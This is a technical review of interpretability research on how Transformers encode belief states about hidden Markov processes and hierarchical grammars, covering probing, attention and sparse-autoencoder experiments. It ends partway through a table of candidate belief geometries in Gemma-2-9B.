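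Three probabilities that sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle, with one corner for each state. Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy near that token's corner, and the next token maps that copy to an even smaller one. Repeating this indefinitely produces a fractal, which is the set of beliefs the reader can reach.

The Transformer had four layers with one attention head each, vectors of 64 coordinates and a context of ten tokens. Shai and colleagues trained it only to predict the next token. They then ran it on every possible sequence and fitted a linear regression

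$$b\approx Wa+c,$$

where $a$ is the final-layer vector and $b$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives for the same sequence. The regression found a two-dimensional subspace of the 64 dimensions in which the activations formed the predicted fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce such a picture by overfitting, so Shai and colleagues ran two controls, each 1,000 times. In the first, they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, and the error was similar to the full fit's. In the second, they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, which kept the fractal but broke its connection with the text. The regression then mapped every sequence to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved.

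These controls rule out overfitting, but the network might still represent only its next-token prediction. In Mess3, each belief state has its own next-token distribution, and a fixed matrix converts one into the other. A network that predicts well must encode that distribution in its final vector. The vector encodes it as log probabilities, which would trace a slightly bent version of the same fractal.

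### Beliefs that the next token does not reveal

The second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), makes it possible to distinguish belief states from next-token predictions, because many of its 36 belief states share the same prediction. It has five hidden states and emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. Shai and colleagues trained the same four-layer architecture on it. No single layer, including the final one, contained the belief geometry, but a linear map recovered it from the concatenated vectors of all the layers.

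One layer can discard information that others keep because their vectors serve different purposes. The network uses the final layer's vector at each position only to predict the next token, while later positions can use vectors from earlier layers through attention. In Zero-One-Random, for example, the final layer could give "01" and "10" the same vector, as long as an earlier layer distinguished them for later predictions. In Mess3, the next-token prediction itself depends on the full belief, so the final layer should preserve the geometry, and it did.

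This argument explains where a belief may disappear, but not why a Transformer would form one. A recurrent network must compress the past into a single state, so that state has to distinguish all relevant beliefs for prediction to be optimal, but a Transformer can go back to the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's implications are less obvious for Transformers, so their finding is empirical.

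They also measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of belief states, and compared it with the distance between the true beliefs and the distance between the next-token predictions. The $R^2$, or share of variation explained, was 0.95 for true beliefs and 0.31 for next-token predictions. In Mess3, both matched the representation distances closely.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.31 is weaker evidence than it appears. The regression had already mapped the activations towards the true beliefs, so a good fit guaranteed a good match with them, and the 0.31 mostly reflects the design of RRXOR. The success of the regression is better evidence, but it should still be treated with some caution because the joined vector has at least 256 coordinates and RRXOR can produce fewer than 1,300 different contexts of up to ten tokens. Shai and colleagues describe the shuffling and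 cross-validation controls only for Mess3.

### How attention changes the update

Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, but attention draws on all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the update becomes under this constraint. They trained one-layer Transformers on Mess3 processes with various settings and found two fractals in the same layer. After the feedforward block, the activations matched the true belief states. Between attention and the feedforward block, they formed a different shape, which the following formula predicts:

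$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid x_s)-\pi\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any token, $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$, and $x_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each token contributes the correction it would justify if it were the only token observed. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $u$, the correction from a token $n$ places back is multiplied by $(1-3u)^n$. With $u=0.15$, the factor is 0.55 per step. The trained attention weights decayed at about this rate, almost regardless of the tokens in the text.

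Adding the corrections overcounts repeated evidence. If $u=0.15$ and each state emits its own token 60% of the time, then after ten As in a row the formula gives state A a probability of 0.92, while Bayes' rule gives 0.82. The feedforward block transforms the formula's geometry into the Bayesian one, though Piotrowski and colleagues do not fully explain how.

The theory also predicts that a network needs at least two attention heads when $u$ is above 1/3, because the factor $1-3u$ is then negative. With $u=0.5$, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so an A counts against state A one step later and in favour of it two steps later. One head can't produce this alternating pattern because attention weights can't be negative, but two heads with opposite value vectors can. In the experiments, networks with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse, and adding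 a second head fixed both problems.

The theory predicted the wrong sign for the embeddings at the first two positions. It also fitted best when each state emitted its own token between 20% and 60% of the time, a range that excludes the 85% used in the original Mess3 experiment.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, describe a similar network without mentioning beliefs. They trained a one-layer, one-head Transformer on another three-state hidden Markov model and found that the Transformer's attention concentrated on a few recent tokens. They then fitted a linear probe for the last eight tokens and combined it with the best linear predictor from those tokens. The combination almost reproduced the network's output weights. They conclude that the network uses a short window of recent tokens.

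The two descriptions are compatible. Piotrowski's constrained belief is a weighted sum over tokens, and distant tokens have little weight. So if a linear map can recover the recent tokens from a vector, a linear map can also recover the constrained belief from it, at least approximately. Linear decoding alone can't determine whether the network computes a belief or keeps a record of recent tokens.

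### A belief split between direction and length

A network can also store part of a belief in the length of a vector. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* studied 45 two-layer networks, each with only one functional attention layer. The text consisted of groups of three tokens, a "parent" and two "children", in random order. Each token had a positive or negative value, and each child matched its parent with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. If the parent came last, the network had to infer its value from the children.

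With a matching probability of 0.8, one positive child makes a positive parent 80% likely, and two make it 94% likely. But attention roughly averaged the two children, and averaging two equal positive values gives the same value as one alone. The coordinate for the parent's value therefore recorded only whether the evidence was positive, negative or balanced.

The strength of the evidence came from the final normalisation, which divides the vector by its overall size. Another part of the vector recorded which of the three variables had appeared, and it shrank when attention averaged two different variables. This made the whole vector smaller, so dividing by its size increased the value coordinate. Before normalisation, that coordinate was the same for 80% and 94%.

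The experimenters also changed the value coordinate after attention and observed the predictions for both the parent and an unseen child. Under Bayes' rule, if the parent is positive with probability 0.8, the child is positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. As they increased or decreased the coordinate, the two predictions changed together in close agreement with the rule. The network therefore uses this one coordinate as a belief about the common cause of both tokens. The same mechanism worked less well on combinations held out of training, where the vector shrank only 67% as much, so the networks underestimated the combined evidence from two children.

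### Several hidden processes at once

Ordinary text has many latent variables at once. Five variables with three states each have $3^5=243$ joint states, so a joint belief has 242 free numbers. If the variables are independent given the observed tokens, five separate beliefs with two free numbers each contain the same information in 10 numbers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these representations a Transformer learns.

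The training data came from five processes run in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3. Each combination of outputs had its own token, so a token such as number 347 did not reveal its five parts. Representing the five beliefs separately would take 10 dimensions, and representing the joint belief would take 135. The main network had four layers and vectors of 120 coordinates, while a larger version had 480, enough for the joint belief. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the main network's activations. Results for the larger network were similar.

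The researchers found the subspace each process occupied by varying that process's outputs while keeping the other four fixed. The five subspaces had a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so they were nearly perpendicular. This separation was already present in the token embeddings, before the first layer.

The low dimension alone is weak evidence that the network represents beliefs. When the processes are independent, the log probability of a combined token is the sum of the log probabilities of its five parts, and these sums vary in only 12 directions. An optimal network therefore needs at most 12 dimensions in its final vector, whatever it represents elsewhere. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues also note that each process's belief corresponds one-to-one with the prediction of its next output, as in the original Mess3 experiment. The right angles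 are more informative because the next-token loss alone does not determine them.

Another experiment tested this preference by replacing some tokens with random ones. A reader can't tell which tokens are random, so the beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level, though the activations later expanded when there was more noise. This suggests that Transformers tend to separate factors even when doing so makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. But the researchers located the subspaces by controlling each process, and they say that finding them without that control will require new tools.

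### A mixture of sources

Training text also comes from many sources, such as forum posts and instruction manuals, and a reader has to work out which source produced the current passage. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, modelled this using two Mess3 processes with the same tokens but different settings. Each sequence comes entirely from one process.

The full belief covers six states and combines uncertainty about which process is running with uncertainty about that process's state. Suppose the reader gives the first process a probability of 0.8 and, assuming that process, gives its states probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first three entries of the belief are then 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. As evidence for the second process accumulates, the triangle for the first shrinks towards a point, so the beliefs across many contexts form a cone.

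This is a stricter test than a single Mess3 process because the belief has five free numbers, while a prediction over three tokens has only two. A linear map from the third layer of a four-layer Transformer recovered the beliefs on new contexts with an $R^2$ of about 0.985. An untrained network reached about 0.45, because even random weights preserve much information about the tokens. Ray and colleagues report that the geometry is cleanest when training starts from small weights, so the result depends partly on the training set-up.

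### Latent variables that the prompt reveals

In some tasks, the latent variable is a rule that differs from one prompt to the next. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, each new token depends on only one earlier token, up to $m$ places back. Hidden weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ determine how often each distance applies. The weights change with every sequence, but the transition probabilities between tokens stay the same. The network can therefore learn the transition probabilities in training but has to infer the weights from the prompt.

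Suppose $m=2$, and the table gives the current token a probability of 0.6 after the token one place back and 0.2 after the token two places back. If both distances were equally likely beforehand, the nearer token is responsible with probability 0.75. Averaging these responsibilities over the sequence shows which distance usually applies. A network can do this in three layers:

- The first layer's attention weights are the responsibilities for each token.
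- The second layer averages them over the sequence.
- The third layer converts the averages into estimates of $\lambda$, which serve as its attention weights when it combines the earlier tokens.

This calculation is one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to probabilities. Three-layer networks trained from scratch had similar attention patterns to the constructed network and about the same accuracy. A five-layer network performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent. Here, unlike in the common-cause networks, the latent variable was readable from the attention weights.

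*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) examined rules with a numerical parameter in two-layer networks with one head per layer. In one task, the prompt gives pairs such as "5, 9" and "3, 7", and the network has to infer that it should add 4. For each number to add, the researchers averaged the second attention layer's output over many prompts. These averages lay almost exactly on a line, in numerical order, with more than 99.9% of their variation in one direction. When the researchers steered the network with a blend of the vectors for the smallest and largest numbers, it mostly added an intermediate number. In a similar task with points on a circle, steering changed the radius.

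The same paper tested a discrete latent variable in Gemma-2-27B, a pretrained model with 46 layers. For the prompt "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," the answer is Beijing, and the unstated intermediate step is the country. To find it, the researchers copied the output of two attention heads in layer 24 from one run to another. The task in the first run was to give the calling code of a university's country, and the task in the second was to give the capital of a city's country.

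The copied output pushed the second run towards the capital of the first run's country. If the heads had carried the calling code, it would have pushed the run towards a number. The capital typically started hundreds or thousands of places down the model's ranking, but after the intervention it was in the top ten at least 73% of the time and first more than 40% of the time. The heads therefore represented the country separately from the type of answer, which was represented mostly by deeper heads. The effect was strong with 20 examples in the prompt but weak with two, and it was faint in the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

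### When the experimenter already knows the answer

The regression in the belief-state experiments was trained to predict the true beliefs from the network's activations. Its success means a weighted sum of the activations can recover the beliefs, but the network may not compute each belief by updating the previous one. Shai, Marzen and colleagues say they did not test whether their networks contain a circuit for Bayesian updating.

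Decoding scores also need a baseline. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) trained a 12-layer network on text with a hidden variable that stepped around a ring of eight states. A linear probe recovered the ideal beliefs about the hidden state with an $R^2$ of 0.49. But the probe reached 0.41 on a network whose training text had the same eight states without the ring, so most of the score did not depend on the network having learned how the states follow one another.

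Knowing the generator can also make it easy to overlook that other models generate the same process. Shai, Marzen and colleagues point out that there can be infinitely many such hidden Markov models. Mess3 has infinitely many equivalents with three states, because all its transition probabilities are positive and one can blend the states slightly without making any probability negative. The beliefs in an equivalent model are a fixed linear function of the original beliefs, so a linear regression recovers both equally well. The plane of beliefs is therefore a property of the activations, but the experimenter's choice of model determines the corners of the triangle, which are the states a person would name.

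A failed regression would also be inconclusive, because Rick Goldstein built a Transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. In natural language, nobody can calculate the true beliefs to use as a target. Shai, Marzen and colleagues expect those beliefs to have more dimensions than the residual stream, in which case a network could represent them only in compressed form.

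## Experiments on sequences with a known hierarchy

Testing whether a network's layers correspond to levels of abstraction requires text generated from a tree, because a hidden Markov model like Mess3 has only one level of hidden states. Many recent experiments use the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that Cagnetta, Wyart and others introduced in 2024, or a close variant.

The grammar has several levels, each with its own list of $v$ symbols. To generate a sentence, the experimenter picks a symbol from the top level and replaces it with a pair of symbols from the level below, then replaces each of those with a pair from the next level, and so on. After $L$ rounds, this produces a sentence of $2^L$ tokens. Each symbol has $m$ possible pairs, all equally likely, which the experimenter chooses at random before the experiment starts. No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows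 the rules can recover the whole tree from the tokens.

Here is a small grammar of this kind, with three symbols per level and two pairs per symbol:

$$X\to PQ \text{ or } RR,\qquad Y\to QR \text{ or } PP,\qquad Z\to RQ \text{ or } QP$$

$$P\to ab \text{ or } ca,\qquad Q\to ac \text{ or } bb,\qquad R\to ba \text{ or } cb$$

The symbol $X$ can become $PQ$ and then "abbb". *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) calls pairs with the same parent synonyms, such as "ab" and "ca", which both come from $P$. Swapping one for the other doesn't affect the rest of the sentence, so a reader who has seen "ab" needs to remember only $P$.

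Remembering $P$ helps with prediction. In this grammar, $P$ can be followed by $P$ or $Q$ but never by $R$. If the third token is b, the second pair must be "bb", because $P$ has no pair that begins with b, so the fourth token must be b. A reader who had forgotten the first pair would think a and b equally likely.

The hidden symbols can also be discovered without labels, because synonyms such as "ab" and "ca" occur in the same contexts. Korchinski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a clustering algorithm based on this idea recovers every hidden level except the top one, up to a renaming of the symbols. The top symbol cannot be recovered because, if sentences end after four tokens, the six pairs $PQ$, $RR$, $QR$, $PP$, $RQ$ and $QP$ all have probability 1/6, and nothing in the text indicates that $PQ$ and $RR$ share a parent.

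### What four positions can hold

Suppose that "abbb" is the beginning of a longer sentence and that a Transformer reads it from left to right. Position 1 sees only "a" at every layer. Position 2 sees "ab" and can work out $P$, and position 4 is the first that can work out $X$. If each layer works out one level of the tree, the positions hold the following:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
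|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | b | b |
| After layer 1 | a | P | b | Q |
| After layer 2 | a | P | b and P | X |

In layer 1, positions 2 and 4 each combine two tokens into their parent. In layer 2, position 3 gets $P$ from position 2 and uses it to predict the fourth token, while position 4 combines $P$ and $Q$ into the grandparent $X$. Position 4 can then drop both parents, since $X$ contains all their information about the rest of the sentence.

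The scheme, from Cagnetta and Acevedo's *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), is an idealisation. Position 4 can attend to all four tokens in layer 1, so a large enough feedforward block could compute $X$ in that layer. Whether trained networks move up one level of the hierarchy per layer is an empirical question.

### Cutting the tree at a chosen level

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 16-token sentences generated by a tree with four levels of branching and four symbols. Unlike the Random Hierarchy Model, the paper's grammar uses the same rules at every level and makes some pairs more likely than others.

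They could also remove the upper levels of the hierarchy with what they call a filtering parameter, $k$. At $k=0$ the tree is intact. At higher values, the symbols $k$ levels below the root depend on the root but not on one another, and the normal rules apply from there down. With $k=2$, for example, a sentence consists of four blocks of four tokens, each with its own small tree and related to the others only through the root. With $k=4$, all the individual tokens are related only through the root.

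The networks were bidirectional encoders with four layers and one attention head per layer. Some learned to predict the root and others to fill in a masked token. In both tasks, their probabilities were close to those of belief propagation, which is exact on these trees. For masked tokens, the probabilities also agreed on sequences of random symbols, though with more scatter.

In a more telling test, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained networks to predict the root of filtered sentences and tested them on unfiltered ones. The networks were exactly as accurate as belief propagation that wrongly assumed the filtered grammar. A collection of shortcuts seems unlikely to produce the same shortfall at each level of filtering, although this test compares only outputs.

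To study the internal computation, the researchers first averaged attention maps over 10,000 inputs to the mask-filling networks. With fully filtered text, attention was nearly uniform. With $k=3$ it concentrated on neighbouring tokens, and with an intact tree it covered larger blocks in each successive layer. The bracket experiments of Wen and colleagues showed that attention patterns can mislead, so the probes matter more.

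Each probe was a small two-layer network that read one token's vector at one layer and predicted one of the token's ancestors. Probes at layer 1 recovered the parent well, probes at layer 2 also recovered the grandparent, and so on, with accuracy falling for ancestors above the layer's own level. All probes were trained on the same number of examples, so differences between layers are unlikely to come from the probes. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained probes on only the first and last positions and tested them everywhere, accuracy fell but the order of the layers stayed the same. Networks trained on filtered text contained accurate information only about ancestors below the cut.

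All these networks had as many layers as the tree had levels, but networks with fewer than four layers could also reach the best possible accuracy at naming the root of a four-level tree. Three-layer networks needed about as much data as four-layer ones, and only one-layer networks needed far more. Naming the root is a forgiving test, because the final readout sees all 16 positions. But a three-layer network that solves a four-level tree must handle more than one level in some layer or in the readout, so a layer's number doesn't indicate which level of the tree it holds.

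Four layers is also surprisingly few, because belief propagation takes eight steps here to send messages up the tree and back down. Garnier-Brun and colleagues built a four-layer Transformer by hand that avoids the downward pass by storing 16 extra numbers per token, though they don't claim that training produces this solution. According to *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Zhou and colleagues showed in 2026 that on trees of fixed shape the upward pass is enough, with the downward pass collapsing into one final layer, and that Transformers can learn this solution.

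### Replacing a symbol or only its wording

A probe that recovers $P$ from a vector doesn't show whether the vector also records which synonym appeared. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, tested for this by editing the input. In one kind of edit, they replaced a hidden symbol with a random one and regenerated everything below it. In the other, they kept the symbol and changed only the rule that expands it. In the small grammar above, changing "ab" to "ba" replaces $P$ with $R$, while changing it to "ca" keeps $P$. If a vector changes under the first kind of edit but not the second, it encodes the symbol without recording which synonym appeared.

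The experiments used four-layer Transformers without feedforward blocks, trained to predict the last token of 16, and compared the final layer's vectors before and after each edit. Early in training, the vectors depended mainly on the token just before the missing one. Sensitivity to hidden symbols then appeared one level at a time, starting with the lowest. At each stage, the vectors changed strongly when the symbol changed, while their similarity after a change of wording alone returned to nearly 1. This is better evidence of abstraction than a probe score because it shows what information the vector leaves out.

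Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every place in the sentence, gave the same result with less data. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues predicts that each further level multiplies the data needed by about $m$ for a convolutional network and about $m^2$ for a Transformer (6 and 36 when $m=6$). The measured learning curves agreed with both predictions. Convolutional networks need less data because they can learn a rule at the easiest position and apply it everywhere, which these Transformers apparently did not do. A Transformer may therefore learn the same variable at different times, and perhaps in different forms, at two positions that play the same role in the grammar. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, have since proved that gradient descent can learn such grammars one layer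 at a time, but their proof is for convolutional networks.

### Trees whose shape varies

In all the experiments so far, position 4 always completes a grandparent. English phrases don't end at fixed positions, so a reader has to work out where they end as well as what they are.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already studied this harder problem. Their main grammars had seven levels, a symbol could expand into two or three others, and sentences had up to 729 tokens. Because most levels had only three symbols, many short strings could be parsed in several ways. They trained 12-layer networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict the next token. Linear probes recovered the hidden symbols almost perfectly. Tokens also attended to the ends of the nearest phrases, sometimes hundreds of tokens back. A dynamic-programming parser needs this information because it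 analyzes a long stretch by joining the analyses of two shorter ones.

Encoders such as BERT did not encode the symbols nearly as well, and Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that they struggle with deep structure. They also found that a version of GPT that always averaged uniformly over windows of several lengths learned the harder grammars better than the original GPT-2 design did. So these networks learn to attend to phrase boundaries, but they can learn the grammars without doing so. Nandakumar and colleagues describe the probes as applied to the final layer, so the high scores are little evidence of what happens at different depths.

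*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* adds variable branching to the Random Hierarchy Model, so that a three-level grammar has 1,872 possible tree shapes. A string such as "abb" could now be one group of three, or a pair followed by the start of another group. A parser working upwards from the tokens will find phrases that aren't in the actual tree, and has to use the wider context to reject them.

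In networks trained to predict the last token, the deepest hidden symbols were easiest to find in the middle layers, and the second half of the network gradually refined the prediction. The most abstract latent variables may therefore be missing from the last layer. Early in training, only the first few layers were useful, and they used local information. Every branching in the test sentences was three-way, a shape that occurred in about one in 8,000 training sentences, so the networks had not simply memorised it.

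It is less clear that networks usually learn a hierarchy from the bottom up. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports that Transformers trained on other context-free grammars improved on all subgrammars in parallel and had trouble with deep recursion. The stages seen with the Random Hierarchy Model probably result partly from its design, because its random rules make the correlations produced by higher levels much weaker than those from lower levels.

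### How much of a vector each variable takes up

Cagnetta and Acevedo return to fixed trees but measure the contents of every layer and position in much more detail. Their grammar has 32 symbols per level, eight pairs per symbol and five levels, so each sentence has 32 tokens and 31 hidden symbols. They trained a five-layer GPT-2-style network on 268 million sentences until its predictions were almost optimal.

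They predicted the vector from all 63 symbols in the tree, including the tokens, whereas a probe predicts a hidden symbol from the vector. They call each symbol's contribution its code, and a code's strength is the share of the vector's variance that it accounts for. The residual is the part of the vector that no sum of these codes can reproduce.

Reversing the regression solves a problem with probes. If a vector contains only the token "a", a probe for the parent will still score above chance, because "a" makes some parents more likely than others. In this network, probes recovered a parent with an $R^2$ of 11% to 23% wherever its children were encoded. In the reversed regression, the token already explains the vector, so the parent's code is exactly zero. Probes are even less informative at the start of a sentence. Only 256 token pairs can occupy the first two positions, and the vectors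 have 768 coordinates, so a linear probe could recover any function of the pair even from a randomly initialised layer.

The measured codes closely match the small example at the first four positions. After layer 1, the parent accounts for 99% of the variance at position 2 and 95% at position 4. At position 3, the current token accounts for 92% and the previous parent for 5%. After layer 2, those shares at position 3 are 34% and 49%, and the grandparent accounts for 99% of the variance at position 4. The pattern repeats along the sentence, though it is somewhat less distinct at positions that complete larger units.

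The results for layers 3 and 4 are less clear-cut. Layer 3 encodes the great-grandparent at position 8 with a strength of 83%. The strength falls to 71% and 42% at the next two positions and keeps fading until position 16, where the great-grandparent's own parent is complete. But layer 3 also begins to encode that parent before all 16 of its tokens have appeared, then drops the code at position 16, when the tokens are first sufficient to determine it. Layer 4 encodes the same variable at position 16 with a strength of only 7.5%. The residual in layer 4 is 30% to 50% at most positions, so a large part of each vector consists of combinations that can't be assigned to single variables.

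In layer 5, the codes for completed phrases have mostly disappeared, and at several positions the next token takes up more of the vector than the current one. The rule of one level per layer holds well for two of the five layers. These numbers come from one grammar and one training run, and nobody knows how much they would vary with another grammar or run.

### Persistence and autocorrelation

A variable that stays encoded over several positions makes the vectors at those positions alike. Cagnetta and Acevedo use this to look for latent variables without knowing what they are. They subtract the average vector, rescale so that the average squared length is one, and compute

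$$c_\ell(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\big],$$

where $\phi^{(\ell)}_T$ is the vector at position $T$ in layer $\ell$. This is the autocorrelation at lag $\tau$. Applied to the tokens themselves, it measures how much more often than chance the same token appears at both places. Applied to a deeper layer, it measures something similar for the variables encoded there, provided that the network writes a variable in the same direction at both positions.

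By position 31, the synthetic network has read a complete pair (positions 29–30), a complete block of four (25–28) and a complete block of eight (17–24). The codes for these blocks first appear at positions 30, 28 and 24, which are 1, 3 and 7 steps back, so the autocorrelation should fall in steps after those lags. In layer 4 it fell by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8.

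A code that is weak at one position can still contribute to the autocorrelation if it is strong at the other. In layer 3, the block of eight accounts for 2.6% of the variance at position 31 and 90% at position 24. If its directions at the two positions match perfectly, this alone contributes $\sqrt{0.026\times0.90}\approx0.15$ to the autocorrelation at lag 7.

Cagnetta and Acevedo report that shared codes explain 55% to 95% of the measured autocorrelation in layer 4. The share differs between short and long lags. At lags 4 to 7, the code for the block of eight alone accounts for 74% to 83%. At lags 1 to 3, the three completed variables together account for only 32% to 52%, codes for phrases still in progress add some, and the unexplained residual contributes 30% to 44%. Shared codes therefore explain the autocorrelation best at lags where a single variable accounts for most of it.

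The steps also appeared one after another during training, each roughly one stage after the network's learning of the corresponding variable was visible in its loss. Before training, the autocorrelation was the same at all lags and higher in deeper layers, because attention was nearly uniform and every position received an average of much the same tokens. A long flat tail that grows with depth can therefore arise in a network that has learned nothing. In the trained network, the autocorrelation did not keep growing through the last layer, as layer 4 had the same steps as layer 3 at a quarter to half the height.

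### The same measurement in pretrained models

For pretrained models, Cagnetta and Acevedo used features from sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for the unknown latent variables. They ran Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B, the small Pythia-160M and two sizes of Gemma 2 on text from Wikipedia and The Pile, a mixed collection. A feature's persistence is the average number of consecutive tokens on which it is active. For each layer they kept the 1,000 most frequently active features.

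In all five models, persistence grew with depth, mainly over the first half of the network, and levelled off or dipped slightly in the last quarter. Autocorrelation, summed over lags, also grew with depth. Across the layers of a model, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model, the text and whether persistence was measured by its mean or median. By itself this is modest evidence, because any two quantities that rise with depth will be correlated across layers.

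The spans are also short. In Gemma 2 2B, mean persistence on The Pile rose from 1.1 tokens to 1.8. A few features stay active for tens of tokens, but the typical feature's span is much shorter than a topic's. The estimate depends somewhat on how interruptions are counted, since a weakly active feature can drop below the autoencoder's threshold for one token and then return. Ignoring one-token gaps raised the mean by 10% to 44%, depending on the layer, but didn't change the overall pattern.

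Features could have longer runs simply because they are active more often. To check, the researchers shuffled the tokens' positions within each text after the model had processed it. Suppose a feature is active on the first four of eight tokens:

$$11110000\ \longrightarrow\ 10110010$$

After shuffling, it is still active on half the tokens, but its single run of four has become runs of one, two and one, averaging 1.3. If frequency explained the growth in persistence, that growth would remain after shuffling. In Gemma 2 2B, shuffling reduced mean persistence to between 1.1 and 1.3 at every layer, so nearly all the growth comes from the order of the tokens.

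Shuffling had a different effect on autocorrelation. A flat component remained at all lags, and it was larger in deeper layers. It comes from the average vector of each text, which reordering can't change. That average may well contain real latent variables that last for the whole excerpt of roughly 200 tokens, such as the topic or the language, but it could equally reflect other things that all positions in a text share. When Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted the average, the summed autocorrelation rose over the first half of the network and then stayed roughly level. This brought it closer to the persistence profile for most models, but the match got worse for Gemma 2 9B.

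They then took a run of tokens on which a persistent feature was active, deleted the feature's direction from every vector except the last, and measured how much the similarity to that last vector fell. Deleting one persistent feature reduced the autocorrelation by 3% to 13%, while deleting a feature that was active at the start of the run but did not persist reduced it by less than 1%.

The contrast is real, but part of it follows from how the experiment measures similarity. A direction that is strongly present at both ends of a run contributes to the dot product, so removing it should lower the result. The control features were also weaker. In Gemma 2 9B, they accounted for a median of 0.29% of a vector's squared length where they were active, compared with 1.2% for the persistent features. The experiment measures similarity between vectors, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the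 feature to predict anything.

The results apply to latent variables only to the extent that the autoencoder features are good stand-ins for them. The autoencoders recovered at least 70% of the vectors' squared length at every layer, excluding a few tokens with extremely large activations. Deleting all active features left between a third and more than half of the autocorrelation in place. Unlike later versions with a time structure, these autoencoders treat each token separately in training, which therefore doesn't favour long runs. But each layer has its own autoencoder and its own set of 1,000 features, so a change in persistence from one layer to the next could come partly from differences between the dictionaries.

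In Pythia-160M, deleting a feature also reduced the similarity to tokens just after its run by 7% to 9%, even though the autoencoder counted the feature as inactive there. Some runs may therefore end because the feature's activation falls below the autoencoder's threshold, while the model still carries the variable. Autocorrelation would also miss a variable that a model kept for a hundred tokens but wrote in a different direction at each position. To find out how common this is, Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest comparing all pairs of coordinates between two positions instead of only matching ones.

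## The search for hidden-state structure in pretrained language models

Shai and colleagues knew the correct beliefs for their small networks, but no such target exists for ordinary web text. Researchers have therefore searched pretrained models for the shapes that beliefs would form, planted a hidden variable in realistic text, and written prompts with a hidden variable they control.

### Triangles in Gemma-2-9B

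The beliefs about Mess3's three hidden states lay in a triangle, and beliefs about four states would lie in a tetrahedron. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for such shapes in layer 20 of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, starting with a published sparse autoencoder that has 16,384 features, about 68 of them active on a typical token.

If beliefs about one hidden variable lie in a plane, the directions of several features should lie close to that plane. Levinson grouped the features with a relative of k-means clustering that assigns each direction to the nearest low-dimensional subspace instead of the nearest point. One run made 512 groups and another made 768. Sparse autoencoders can learn different dictionaries from different random seeds, so the features of another autoencoder might well have formed different groups.

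For each candidate group, Levinson kept only that group's contribution to the activation vectors and fitted AANet, an autoencoder that describes each point by its closeness to a few corners. The closeness weights are never negative and sum to one, so they have the same form as a belief. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 place a point near the first corner of a triangle. Levinson tried two to seven corners and looked for the number after which adding more barely improved the fit. The main candidates were thirteen groups of 4 to 26 features each, of which eleven were triangles and two were tetrahedra.

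Levinson first tried the method on a small Transformer trained on five hidden processes at once. The method recovered all five without labels, with an $R^2$ between 0.31 and 0.89. But these figures come from the best of many settings, and for Gemma there are no ground-truth beliefs against which to compare settings.

### Separating beliefs from accidental shapes

A triangle can also appear by accident. Suppose three features respond to formal, casual and technical text, and only one is active at a time. AANet would find a triangle with one corner per feature, but the weights would add nothing to what the active feature already shows. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact.

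To rule it out, Levinson tested whether the weights predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. For each of the 50 tokens whose probability varied most, one linear model predicted the log probability from the weights, and others predicted it from each feature alone. Levinson ran the test on text positions near the corners and again on positions in the interior, where a belief would be uncertain.

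Three candidates passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two passed both, so five of the 13 passed at least once:

| Candidate | Suggested meaning | Near corners | Interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | Syntactic role | Pass | Pass | Not eligible |
| 512_229 | Syntactic complexity | Pass | Pass | Not eligible |
| 512_471 | Grammatical person or complexity | Fail | Pass | Not eligible |
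| 512_504 | Syntactic role | Fail | Pass | Not eligible |
| 768_596 | Grammatical person | Pass | Fail | 0.419 |

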